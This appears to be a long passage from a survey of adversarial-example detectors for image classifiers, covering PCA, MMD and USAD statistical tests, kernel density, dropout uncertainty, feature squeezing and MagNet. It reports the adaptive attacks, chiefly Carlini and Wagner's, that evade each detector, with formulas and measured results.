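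The detector therefore depended on MNIST's blank border, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset. The high AUCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for CIFAR-10 probably reflect larger changes to the images. Their fast gradient sign images moved each value by 10/255, an L2 distortion of about 2.2, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

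To bypass the detector, Carlini and Wagner used full knowledge of it and let the attack change only the first $k$ components. The coordinates on the later components, and therefore the score, stay the same as for the clean image. The earlier attempt at evasion may have failed because its loss uses logarithms. These are defined only inside the allowed range, and on MNIST almost any step that changes a border pixel leaves that range.

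### Classifiers that use only the first components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed training the classifier on only the first $k$ components of each image. Their defense assumes that it is difficult to fool the classifier with a small change confined to those components. It hardens the classifier but never rejects an input, so it isn't a detector, though Carlini and Wagner included it among the ten methods they evaluated.

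The reasoning is clearest for a linear classifier, where a component that varies little needs a large weight to influence the output. If one component has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, the second needs ten times the weight to have the same influence, so a change of 0.01 along it moves the output ten times as far as the same change along the first. Removing the low-variance components prevents the attacker from using the directions where small changes affect the output most, and the classifier loses little information.

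This worked well for a linear classifier on MNIST. With 80 components, an attacker who knew the defense and had an L2 budget of 0.5 succeeded 20% of the time, down from 99%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The gain was smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. To fool 90% of images, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a budget of 2.16 with 40 components, compared with 1.5 without the defense. Bhagoji and colleagues also reported that the method barely helped a convolutional network, which is the usual type for images and relies on relationships between neighboring pixels.

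Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the small network, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The most robust version kept 25 and took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the version that kept all 784. But almost any undefended convolutional network was more robust than the 25-component version, and more accurate (99.5% compared with about 97%).

To separate the effect of PCA from that of the network design, they then projected each image onto its first principal components, converted the result back into pixels, and trained a convolutional network on these simplified images. This network was no harder to attack than one trained on the original images. Adversarial examples therefore don't depend on the last components, and an attacker can avoid using them with little or no added difficulty.

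### Statistics of hidden layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to a classifier's hidden layers. They started with a late layer of VGG, a large ImageNet classifier, and compared 50,000 clean images with 4,000 adversarial ones. On the first two components, the groups overlapped completely. On the last 1,000 or so, some adversarial images were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A detector that used these components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because the components contribute almost nothing to the classification. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the unusual values and still fool the classifier.

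Li and Li's final detector uses earlier, convolutional layers. Each layer outputs a stack of small images, one for each pattern it detects. The detector treats the pixels of these images as a sample and summarizes them with statistics such as the minimum, the maximum, the quartiles and the average size of the PCA coordinates. These statistics are the input to a series of linear classifiers, one per layer. The detector accepts an image as soon as one classifier labels it normal, and otherwise passes it to the next. It reached an AUC of 0.907 on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and an accuracy of 90.7% on VGG.

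Li and Li expected these statistics to resist gradient-based attacks. Carlini and Wagner did not need to test this, because their ordinary attack already evaded the detector. Even after training on examples from that attack, the detector's first stage caught only 62% of adversarial images on MNIST and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%.

Carlini and Wagner also reported that the full series of classifiers flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These numbers may overstate the original design's false alarm rate, because they describe a detector that rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false alarms accumulate across stages. Li and Li's version accepts an image if any stage classifies it as clean. Still, such a weak first stage would limit either version. Li and Li also tested their detector on ImageNet, but Carlini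 and Wagner didn't, so the evidence there is thinner.

Work on PCA continued after these results. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) trained a classifier on a new summary of an image's principal components and reported a detection rate of 93.36%. The paper describes the difference between clean and adversarial images as an underlying property of the dataset. Given the earlier problem with MNIST's borders, this is a reason to check where the difference comes from.

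### Comparing two sets of images

A difference too faint to see in one image may become clear across many. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, the paper that proposed the extra "adversarial" class, also describes a test that compares a set of suspicious images with a set of clean ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two images are. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. For images $x$ and $x'$ from one source and $y$ and $y'$ from the other,

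$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the first set, 0.5 within the second and 0.4 between them, the squared MMD is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3. If both sets come from the same source, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Even two clean sets differ a little by chance, so the test must estimate how large a chance difference can be. A permutation test does this by pooling all the images, repeatedly dividing them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computing the MMD each time. If 120 of 10,000 random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.012. A common rule is to conclude that the sets come from different sources when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits false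 alarms to about 5% of clean sets.

Grosse and colleagues reported that a statistical test could reliably detect the fast gradient sign method from 50 MNIST images, and that 100 were enough for JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Even 500 images were not enough to detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, so the test seemed to depend on fairly large changes to the images.

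The Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, and the test failed against it, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. On MNIST, the test found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images in sets of 100. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with all 10,000 test images. In theory, MMD with a suitable kernel detects any difference between two distributions if the sets are large enough, but the defender can't control how many adversarial images an attacker submits.

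### A more sensitive test on hidden features

Later researchers applied MMD to the classifier's hidden features instead of to pixels, which made the test more sensitive. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD still responds mainly to shifts in the average position of the features, while attacks may change how widely the features spread or how stable they are. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, measures both.

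The first measure, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the two sets are. If $f(x)$ stands for the hidden features of image $x$, the spread of a set is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(f(x),f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[k(f(x),f(x'))]$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. If the average similarity is 0.3 for clean images and 0.5 for the suspicious set, $V$ is 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, and the variance discrepancy is $(0.7 - 0.5)^2 = 0.04$.

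For the second measure, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and records how its hidden features vary together in a covariance matrix. It then applies the MMD formula to these matrices to see whether suspicious images respond to noise differently from clean ones. USAD combines the two measures, accounting for how much they vary and overlap on clean data, and uses a permutation test to set the threshold.

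On CIFAR-10, with PGD changes of up to 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of 10 adversarial images. An earlier MMD test on hidden features flagged 29% of such batches. Both allowed false alarms on about 5% of clean batches.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked each statistic with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each test flagged.

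| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 20 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise alone | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The variance measure, which did best against ordinary PGD, was the easiest to evade. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can control the spread of the features fairly easily but can't make an adversarial image respond normally to noise while still fooling the classifier. That is plausible, but the combined test held up far better than either of its parts, which could also mean that the attack optimized the more complicated loss poorly, as happened with some learned detectors.

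An attacker can also hide adversarial images among clean ones. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch came from ordinary PGD and the rest were clean, USAD flagged only 35% of batches. The variance measure alone flagged 78%, but an adaptive attack evades that measure most easily. An attacker could combine both tactics by sending a few images at a time, each designed to keep the statistics normal.

### A batch is not an input

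Results for batches may look much better than results for single images even when the signal is the same. Suppose a score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of image, with an average of 0 on clean images and 0.5 on adversarial ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector using this score catches about 13% of individual adversarial images. Averaging the score over 50 images cancels most of the random variation, so at the same false positive rate the detector catches 97% of batches that are entirely adversarial.

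A flag shows that a batch is unusual but doesn't identify the images responsible, so the second figure doesn't mean that the defender can stop 97% of attacks. The defender can discard all 50 images or examine each one by other means. An attacker who needs only one success may not care about the flag, especially if the system has already acted on the adversarial image before the batch is complete.

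Grosse and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their test and added the extra class because of it. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that can alert staff, slow down a suspicious source or trigger a more resource-intensive defense. They also describe a way to rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the result, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

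Even that guarantee is conditional, because the test detects any difference from the clean reference set that affects its two measures. A harmless change in the images that users send could also set it off.

### Density among hidden features

A similar kernel can score one image at a time. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that natural images lie on a manifold, a small region with a complicated shape within the space of all possible images. An attack changes an image in ways that don't occur naturally, so it should push the image off the manifold. A picture of a cat that the classifier now labels "truck" should still lie far from genuine trucks.

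The detector measures this in the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of that layer, $t$ the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $X_t$ the training images of class $t$. The kernel density estimate is

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

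where $\sigma$ determines how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The system rejects the image if the density is too low.

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the class "truck" has three training images. A clean truck lies at squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from them, so its density is (0.607 + 0.368 + 0.135) / 3 = 0.37. The altered cat lies at squared distances of 3, 4 and 5, so its density is (0.050 + 0.018 + 0.007) / 3 = 0.025. With a threshold of 0.1, the system accepts the truck and rejects the cat. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign needed in the exponent. Without it, the cat would score 74 and the truck 4.

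Feinman and colleagues combined the density with a second score, based on how much predictions vary under dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Across several attacks, the combination had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. As expected, the adversarial image had a lower density than the original for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images altered with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels.

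Carlini and Wagner found nearly the opposite. When they ran the L2 version of their attack on a different CIFAR-10 network, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. This can happen because the score compares each image with the class the classifier assigns to it. An attack may move an unusual image of a cat into a region full of trucks, where its density is higher.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, since both the networks and the attacks differed. Feinman and colleagues used an attack with an average L2 distortion of 2.7 on CIFAR-10, many times what the L2 attack needs. But a defender can't choose the attack, and the detector was useless against the L2 attack, even though that attack wasn't designed to evade it.

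### Adding a penalty for being detected

On MNIST, the density detector did catch the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, so an attacker had to take it into account. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their loss:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x') + \max\left(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - b, \; 0\right)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for reaching the wrong label, and $b$ is the median of $-\log \text{KDE}$ on the training images. The penalty is zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. If $b$ is 1.2, the altered cat with a density of 0.025 has a penalty of 3.7 − 1.2 = 2.5. At a density of 0.37, the penalty is zero. The logarithm keeps the penalty manageable when the density is tiny.

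The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then minimizes the full loss starting from that example. The attacker can therefore use one value of $c$ to fool the classifier and another to evade the detector. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of all of them.

The attack bypassed the detector, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, that is an increase from about 19 to 35 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, and people begin to notice the changes. Keeping the defender's data secret did not make the attack harder. It succeeded with the same distortion when the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker built a density estimate from only the other 5%.

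The detector thus made attacks considerably harder on MNIST but no harder on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works much like a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, and that such methods were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. Handwritten images of the same digit resemble each other far more than photographs of trucks do. Carlini and Wagner also found that most of the ten detectors raised the required distortion much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Some that had originally been tested only on MNIST couldn't even detect the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10.

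## Comparing predictions after dropout, blurring or feature squeezing

The last two of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 alter the network or the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. A clean picture of a cat should still get the label "cat" after a light blur. An adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes and often lies just past a decision boundary, so the same blur may restore the correct label. Feature squeezing, a detector from the same year, uses the same idea.

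### Uncertainty under dropout

Dropout randomly switches off a network's units to reduce overfitting, and developers normally use it only during training. Feinman and colleagues, who also designed the density detector, left it on after training, so the same image got a slightly different prediction on each run. They hoped these differences would reveal adversarial examples too close to genuine images for the density score to catch.

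Let $F_r(x)$ be the list of class probabilities on run $r$, out of $L$ runs. The uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

This equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. If two runs both give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the uncertainty is 0. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.3, 0.7), the squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.58, which average 0.70. The average prediction is (0.6, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.52, so the uncertainty is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. The system rejects an image if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

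With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of MNIST images altered with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

To evade it, Carlini and Wagner first reused the function $G$ that had worked against learned detectors, this time with an extra output of $(1 + U(x) - \tau)\max_j Z(x)_j$. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They attributed this to $U$ depending on probabilities instead of logits. With two classes, a probability $p$ changes with the gap between the logits at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. The detector's part of the loss can therefore change by orders of magnitude during the search, and no single value of the constant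 $c$ keeps it in balance with the rest of the loss.

Their next attack left $U$ out of the loss. They drew $K$ copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of units switched off, and added up the usual loss over all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

Here $\ell_{Z_j}$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for copy $j$. If every copy labels the image "truck", a newly drawn copy will probably do the same, and the uncertainty stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes are almost noticeable. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. Averaging over a defense's randomness has since become a standard technique called expectation over transformation.

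Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. An attacker can't predict which units will be off, so the image has to fool many similar networks, as in a transfer attack. Full knowledge of the network therefore helps much less than usual. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer between networks need about four times the normal distortion, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. On MNIST, the images also fooled a network trained on different data 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

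### Confident mistakes

*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which applies the uncertainty score to recordings of brain activity, still repeats this favorable verdict, describing density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of ten defenses against white-box attacks. But the Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the decision boundary, where predictions vary most. An attack that continues past the boundary can reach a region where the network is consistently wrong.

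Feinman and colleagues' own data already showed signs of this problem. When they continued an iterative attack well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, only 4% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than the originals. Their density score compensated for this, since it was lower than the original's for 99% of the same images.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied gaps in dropout uncertainty but also reported that this uncertainty might help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found several errors in the code for that experiment, including applying the softmax function twice. After they corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance.

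Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on dropout and three related methods. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, discarded the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first 12.5%. A CIFAR-10 network with dropout mostly discarded clean images, even against ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector. It scored 23% against that attack with a budget of 8/255, and 20% when the attack also lowered the uncertainty.

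These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distortion of up to about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, more than the average of 1.1 that the 2017 attack needed. Dropout makes the smallest successful attack larger, but it stays within a budget that researchers commonly use.

### Blurring the image

The other detector from 2017 replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. Li and Li proposed this blur to recover the correct label of images their statistical detector had flagged. Blurring raised the share of flagged images whose correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses from almost 0% to 73%. Carlini and Wagner found that it also undid 80% of low-confidence attacks, and that an attacker who didn't account for it needed about three times the distortion. But averaging neighboring pixels is the same as adding a convolutional layer with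 fixed weights. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier as a single network, the required distortion didn't increase. Newer transformations have fared similarly as defenses for classifiers. In *DRIFT* (2025), accuracy with JPEG compression or random combinations of transformations fell close to zero under adaptive attacks.

### Feature squeezing

An attack on a classifier that blurs its input only has to fool the network on the blurred image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, made the attack harder by comparing the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image. They call each simplification method a squeezer and use three kinds.

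Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. To reduce an image to 3 bits, it multiplies each value by 7, rounds to a whole number and divides by 7. Values of 0.30 and 0.33 both become 0.286, so a change from one to the other disappears. Rounding is risky on its own because it can also enlarge small changes. With 1 bit, a value of 0.49 turns black and 0.51 turns white, so an attacker could make a nearly uniform gray image turn into any black-and-white picture.

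Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. If an attack changes one pixel in a patch of 0.2s to 1, the median is still 0.2. Median smoothing therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, which rounding doesn't undo. Non-local means finds similar patches in a larger area and averages them, so random differences cancel while edges remain.

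The detector compares the model's prediction on the original image with its prediction on each squeezed version by computing the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. Each distance ranges from 0 to 2, and the largest is the image's score. The table shows an invented example with probabilities for cat, dog and truck.

| Prediction | Clean cat | Cat altered to look like a dog to the classifier |
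|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 |
| After bit-depth reduction | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 |
| After median smoothing | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| L1 distances | 0.04 and 0.20 | 0.64 and 1.64 |
| Score | 0.20 | 1.64 |

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of those used for tuning exceeded it. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.14. The detector would therefore accept the clean cat, and would reject the altered one only because of median smoothing. This threshold is very permissive. The probability of the predicted label could fall from 0.95 to 0.40 after squeezing, and the detector would still accept the image.

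They tested the detector against up to eleven attacks that ignored it, using 100 original images per dataset. These are the results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset:

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
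| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method and 55% of those from its iterative version. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the older, simpler attacks evaded detection more often. They suspected that these attacks made larger changes, which squeezing removes less easily.

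### Attacks on feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of the detector, beginning with the individual squeezers. An attacker can treat a median filter as part of the network, and the filter didn't increase the required distortion. Bit-depth reduction is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. They calculated the gradient without the rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and restarted from several random points. This succeeded on every image, but the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST with 1 bit, and from 0.21 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 with 3 bits.

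For the joint detector, they followed the gradients of the original and the smoothed predictions together, and kept only images whose score was below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu and colleagues had used for MNIST at the time. This again succeeded on every image:

| Dataset | Distortion without detector | Distortion with joint detector | Average score of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 0.209 |
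| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.168 |

The adversarial CIFAR-10 images received less suspicious scores from the detector than clean images, which averaged 0.225. Their distortion was also lower than the 0.95 for bit-depth reduction alone. But an image that passes the joint detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, so the earlier search probably missed solutions with less distortion. On MNIST, He and colleagues called the distortion very small, which is debatable because it exceeds 3.81, the level at which Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice.

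Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper by running the same attack on their own MNIST classifier with the new threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the old one. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, 44% when it had to turn each digit into the next one, and 24% when it had to reach the least likely label. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

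The limit of 0.3 may make the detector look stronger than it is, because Xu and colleagues clipped the changes from an attack that minimizes L2 distortion. That attack tends to change some pixels by much more than 0.3, and an attack designed for the limit might do better. Some of the robustness on MNIST is probably real, because most pixels are nearly black or white, so a change of 0.3 disappears when the detector rounds to 1 bit. This may not carry over to photographs, which contain many intermediate values. Xu and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they lacked a version of non-local means that would work with it.

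They also tried choosing the cutoff between black and white at random, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. This cut the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attack on three cutoffs at once raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, but many of the resulting digits were unrecognizable. As with dropout, the randomness forced the attacker to make larger changes.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and got past the detector without including it in the attack. They did this mainly by raising $\kappa$, which sets how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others, above the 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. The table shows how often the Carlini-Wagner attack both fooled the classifier and passed the detector when any wrong label counted as a success.

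| Dataset | $\kappa$ | Success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Suppose squeezing lowers the wrong label's lead by 12. If the lead was 10, the label changes and the score is close to 2. If the lead was 50, it is still 38 after squeezing, so both predictions have confidence almost exactly 1 and the score is close to 0. A variant of the attack that also penalizes the L1 size of the change did even better on MNIST, succeeding 80% of the time at $\kappa = 20$.

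Sharma and Chen's results largely refute the original claim for CIFAR-10. At $\kappa = 50$, the changes average about 6.5 per value on a scale of 0 to 255, and the pictures look almost the same. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the squeezers and only has to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer. On MNIST, however, the detector forces attackers to make changes that people may notice.

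### Combining weak detectors

Feature squeezing combines squeezers that cover each other's weaknesses. Warren He and colleagues asked whether combined defenses are generally much stronger than their parts, and tested two more combinations.

The "specialists+1" defense, from Abbasi and Gagné, combines one network trained on all the classes with specialists trained on only some of them. For each class, one specialist covers the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another covers the rest. With ten digits, this makes 21 networks. When their predictions for an image differ, the system's confidence falls and it can reject the image. To attack this defense, Warren He and colleagues added up the attack's loss over every network that could output the target label, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with dropout. On MNIST, they made all those networks give the same wrong label for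 every image. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

The other combination joined three CIFAR-10 detectors that were not designed to work together: the binary network of Gong and colleagues, the hidden-layer network of Metzen and colleagues, and the density detector. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. He and colleagues took the highest of the three outputs, $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$, and used it in the same function $G$ as for a single detector, so the attack always targets the detector with the highest output. The distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is less than 1 per value on a scale of 0 to 255.

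They suspected that transferability helped the attacker, so they made adversarial examples for one detector at a time and tested them on the others.

| Attack designed for | Fools binary network | Fools hidden-layer network | Fools density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector added almost nothing to the two networks, since attacks on them nearly always fooled it as well. Each network stopped about half of the attacks designed for the other, so the combination would look useful in a test that attacked one detector at a time. It offered little protection against an attack on all three, because a small change was enough to fool them all. Three examples can't rule out a better combination, but they show that a defender can't multiply the detectors' miss rates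 as if they were independent.

### Recent versions of the idea

Researchers still build detectors this way. *AEGIS* (2026) describes detection based on instability under transformations as a growing body of work. A related family of detectors adds random noise to the image and examines the logits.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) applies six mild changes to each image: rotation, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and adjustments to brightness and contrast. Its score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the score predicted the classifier's mistakes less well than the classifier's confidence did. It was more useful against PGD attacks not designed to evade it, with an AUC of 0.83 at a budget of 2/255, compared with 0.37 for confidence. At 8/255, the score's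 AUC fell to 0.73 because stronger attacks produce more stable mistakes.

Kalita and Singh also added a penalty for instability to the attack. At 8/255 and a penalty weight of 1, 86% of attacks still fooled the classifier and the AUC was 0.67. At a weight of 5, the AUC fell to 0.05, but only 9% of attacks fooled the classifier. They conclude that an attacker using this loss can rarely achieve both goals. However, the result at a weight of 5 is little evidence about evasion, because the classifier still labeled most of those images correctly and there was no error to detect. They acknowledge that they didn't try stronger adaptive attacks.

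*TriScore* (2026) reports a test with the weight tuned separately for each classifier. The paper's detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, and one of its three components checks whether predictions stay the same when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. With a budget of 4/255 and a single run of 40 steps, the attack fooled the classifiers at least 99.7% of the time. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack also evaded it 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the classifier.

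## Autoencoders and generative models as detectors

A defender can train a model on clean images and use it to check new ones, whereas feature squeezing applies fixed rules such as rounding and smoothing. Like the density detector, this approach assumes that clean images lie on or near a manifold, a low-dimensional surface. If the model has learned this surface, an altered image should lie measurably far from it or have an unusually low likelihood under the model.

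An autoencoder trained to encode and rebuild clean images learns a surface that those images lie close to. Suppose clean images have two pixels that are nearly always equal, so their average is enough to rebuild them. An autoencoder that stores only this average returns (0.6, 0.6) unchanged but turns (0.7, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.6), an L2 error of about 0.14. But an attacker who changes (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7) causes no error, because the new image is also on the surface.

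### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defense from autoencoders that train only on clean images, so it doesn't depend on examples of any particular attack. The simplest of its detectors uses the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - AE(x)\|_p$$

where $AE(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $p$ is 1 or 2. For MNIST, they set each threshold so that the detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean images.

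Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error, so on CIFAR-10 MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. This is the same idea as feature squeezing, with an autoencoder as the squeezer. MagNet measures the difference between the two lists of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

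Here $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most about 0.69. It can be tiny when both predictions are very confident, even if the logits changed a lot, so Meng and Chen first divide the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40. For example, if reconstruction shrinks the gap between the logits from 20 to 8 in a two-class problem, both predictions are still more than 99.9% confident, and the divergence is only 0.0001. At a temperature of 10, the confidences are 88% and 69%, and the divergence is 0.028.

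If no detector rejects the image, a "reformer" passes it through an autoencoder and gives the result to the classifier. This should move an image with a small change back toward the surface. High-confidence attacks tend to cause large reconstruction errors, which the detectors can catch, while the reformer can often undo low-confidence attacks. Meng and Chen noticed a dip in performance at intermediate confidence, where attacks were too strong for the reformer to undo but too weak for the detectors to catch reliably.

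In MagNet's evaluation, a decision counted as correct if the defense either rejected the adversarial example or labeled it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet was correct more than 99% of the time for nine of ten attacks and 92% of the time for the other. But six of the ten attacks were weak, since the classifier labeled at least 72% of the examples from each correctly without any defense. On CIFAR-10, MagNet was correct more than 75% of the time for every attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

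None of these attacks was designed to evade MagNet. Meng and Chen claimed security only against an attacker with limited knowledge. When the attacker knew the reformer, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it practically every time. To make the autoencoders' parameters harder to guess, they trained eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling each other and picked one at random for each test.

In this test, which used only the reformer, the classifier labeled about 81% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacker had optimized each image against only one of the eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when the defender happened to draw that autoencoder and above 90% otherwise, so the 81% is almost entirely due to the seven-in-eight chance of drawing a different one. Meng and Chen expected that fooling all eight would be much harder, but they didn't try it.

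### Thirty-two autoencoders against MagNet

Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, made that attempt without access to the defender's collection. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that fooled all of them at once:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \ell_{R_j}(x') + d \sum_j \max(D_j(x') - \tau_j, \, 0)$$

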